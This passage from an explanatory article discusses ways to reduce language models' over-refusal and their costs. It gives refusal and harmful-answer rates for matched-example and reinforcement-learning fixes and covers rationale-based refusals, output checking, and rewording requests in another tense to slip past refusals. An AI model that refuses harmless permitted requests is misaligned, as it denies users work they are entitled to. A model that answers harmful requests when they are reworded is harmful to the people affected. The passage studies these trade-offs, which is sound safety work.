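The repair also made the model somewhat less safe, with harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. With reinforcement learning instead, matched examples lowered refusals of borderline harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but harmful answers rose from 8% to 25%. The counts rely on refusal keywords, so they may overstate the harm. An increase still makes sense, because real requests lack the single clean feature that marks harm in the toy model. Matched examples don't reduce safety in the toy model, but a model that learns from a few hundred close pairs of real requests will misclassify some harmful ones as harmless.

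Changing the form of the refusals had smaller drawbacks. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the rationale-only models answered a few more openly harmful requests, up to 6% on one benchmark, but they were about as safe as models trained with the stock statement on four benchmarks of disguised requests. The *HARC* training method also reduced both kinds of error by acting on the harm and refusal signals as well as on the text.

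All of these methods still require developers to anticipate how people will phrase requests. Developers can add examples in another tense once someone has noticed the problem, but they can't list every rewording in advance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest also checking the model's outputs, since it should be easier to recognise a harmful answer than to foresee every request that might produce one. Such a check can block harmful answers that the model fails to refuse, but it doesn't help when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request.
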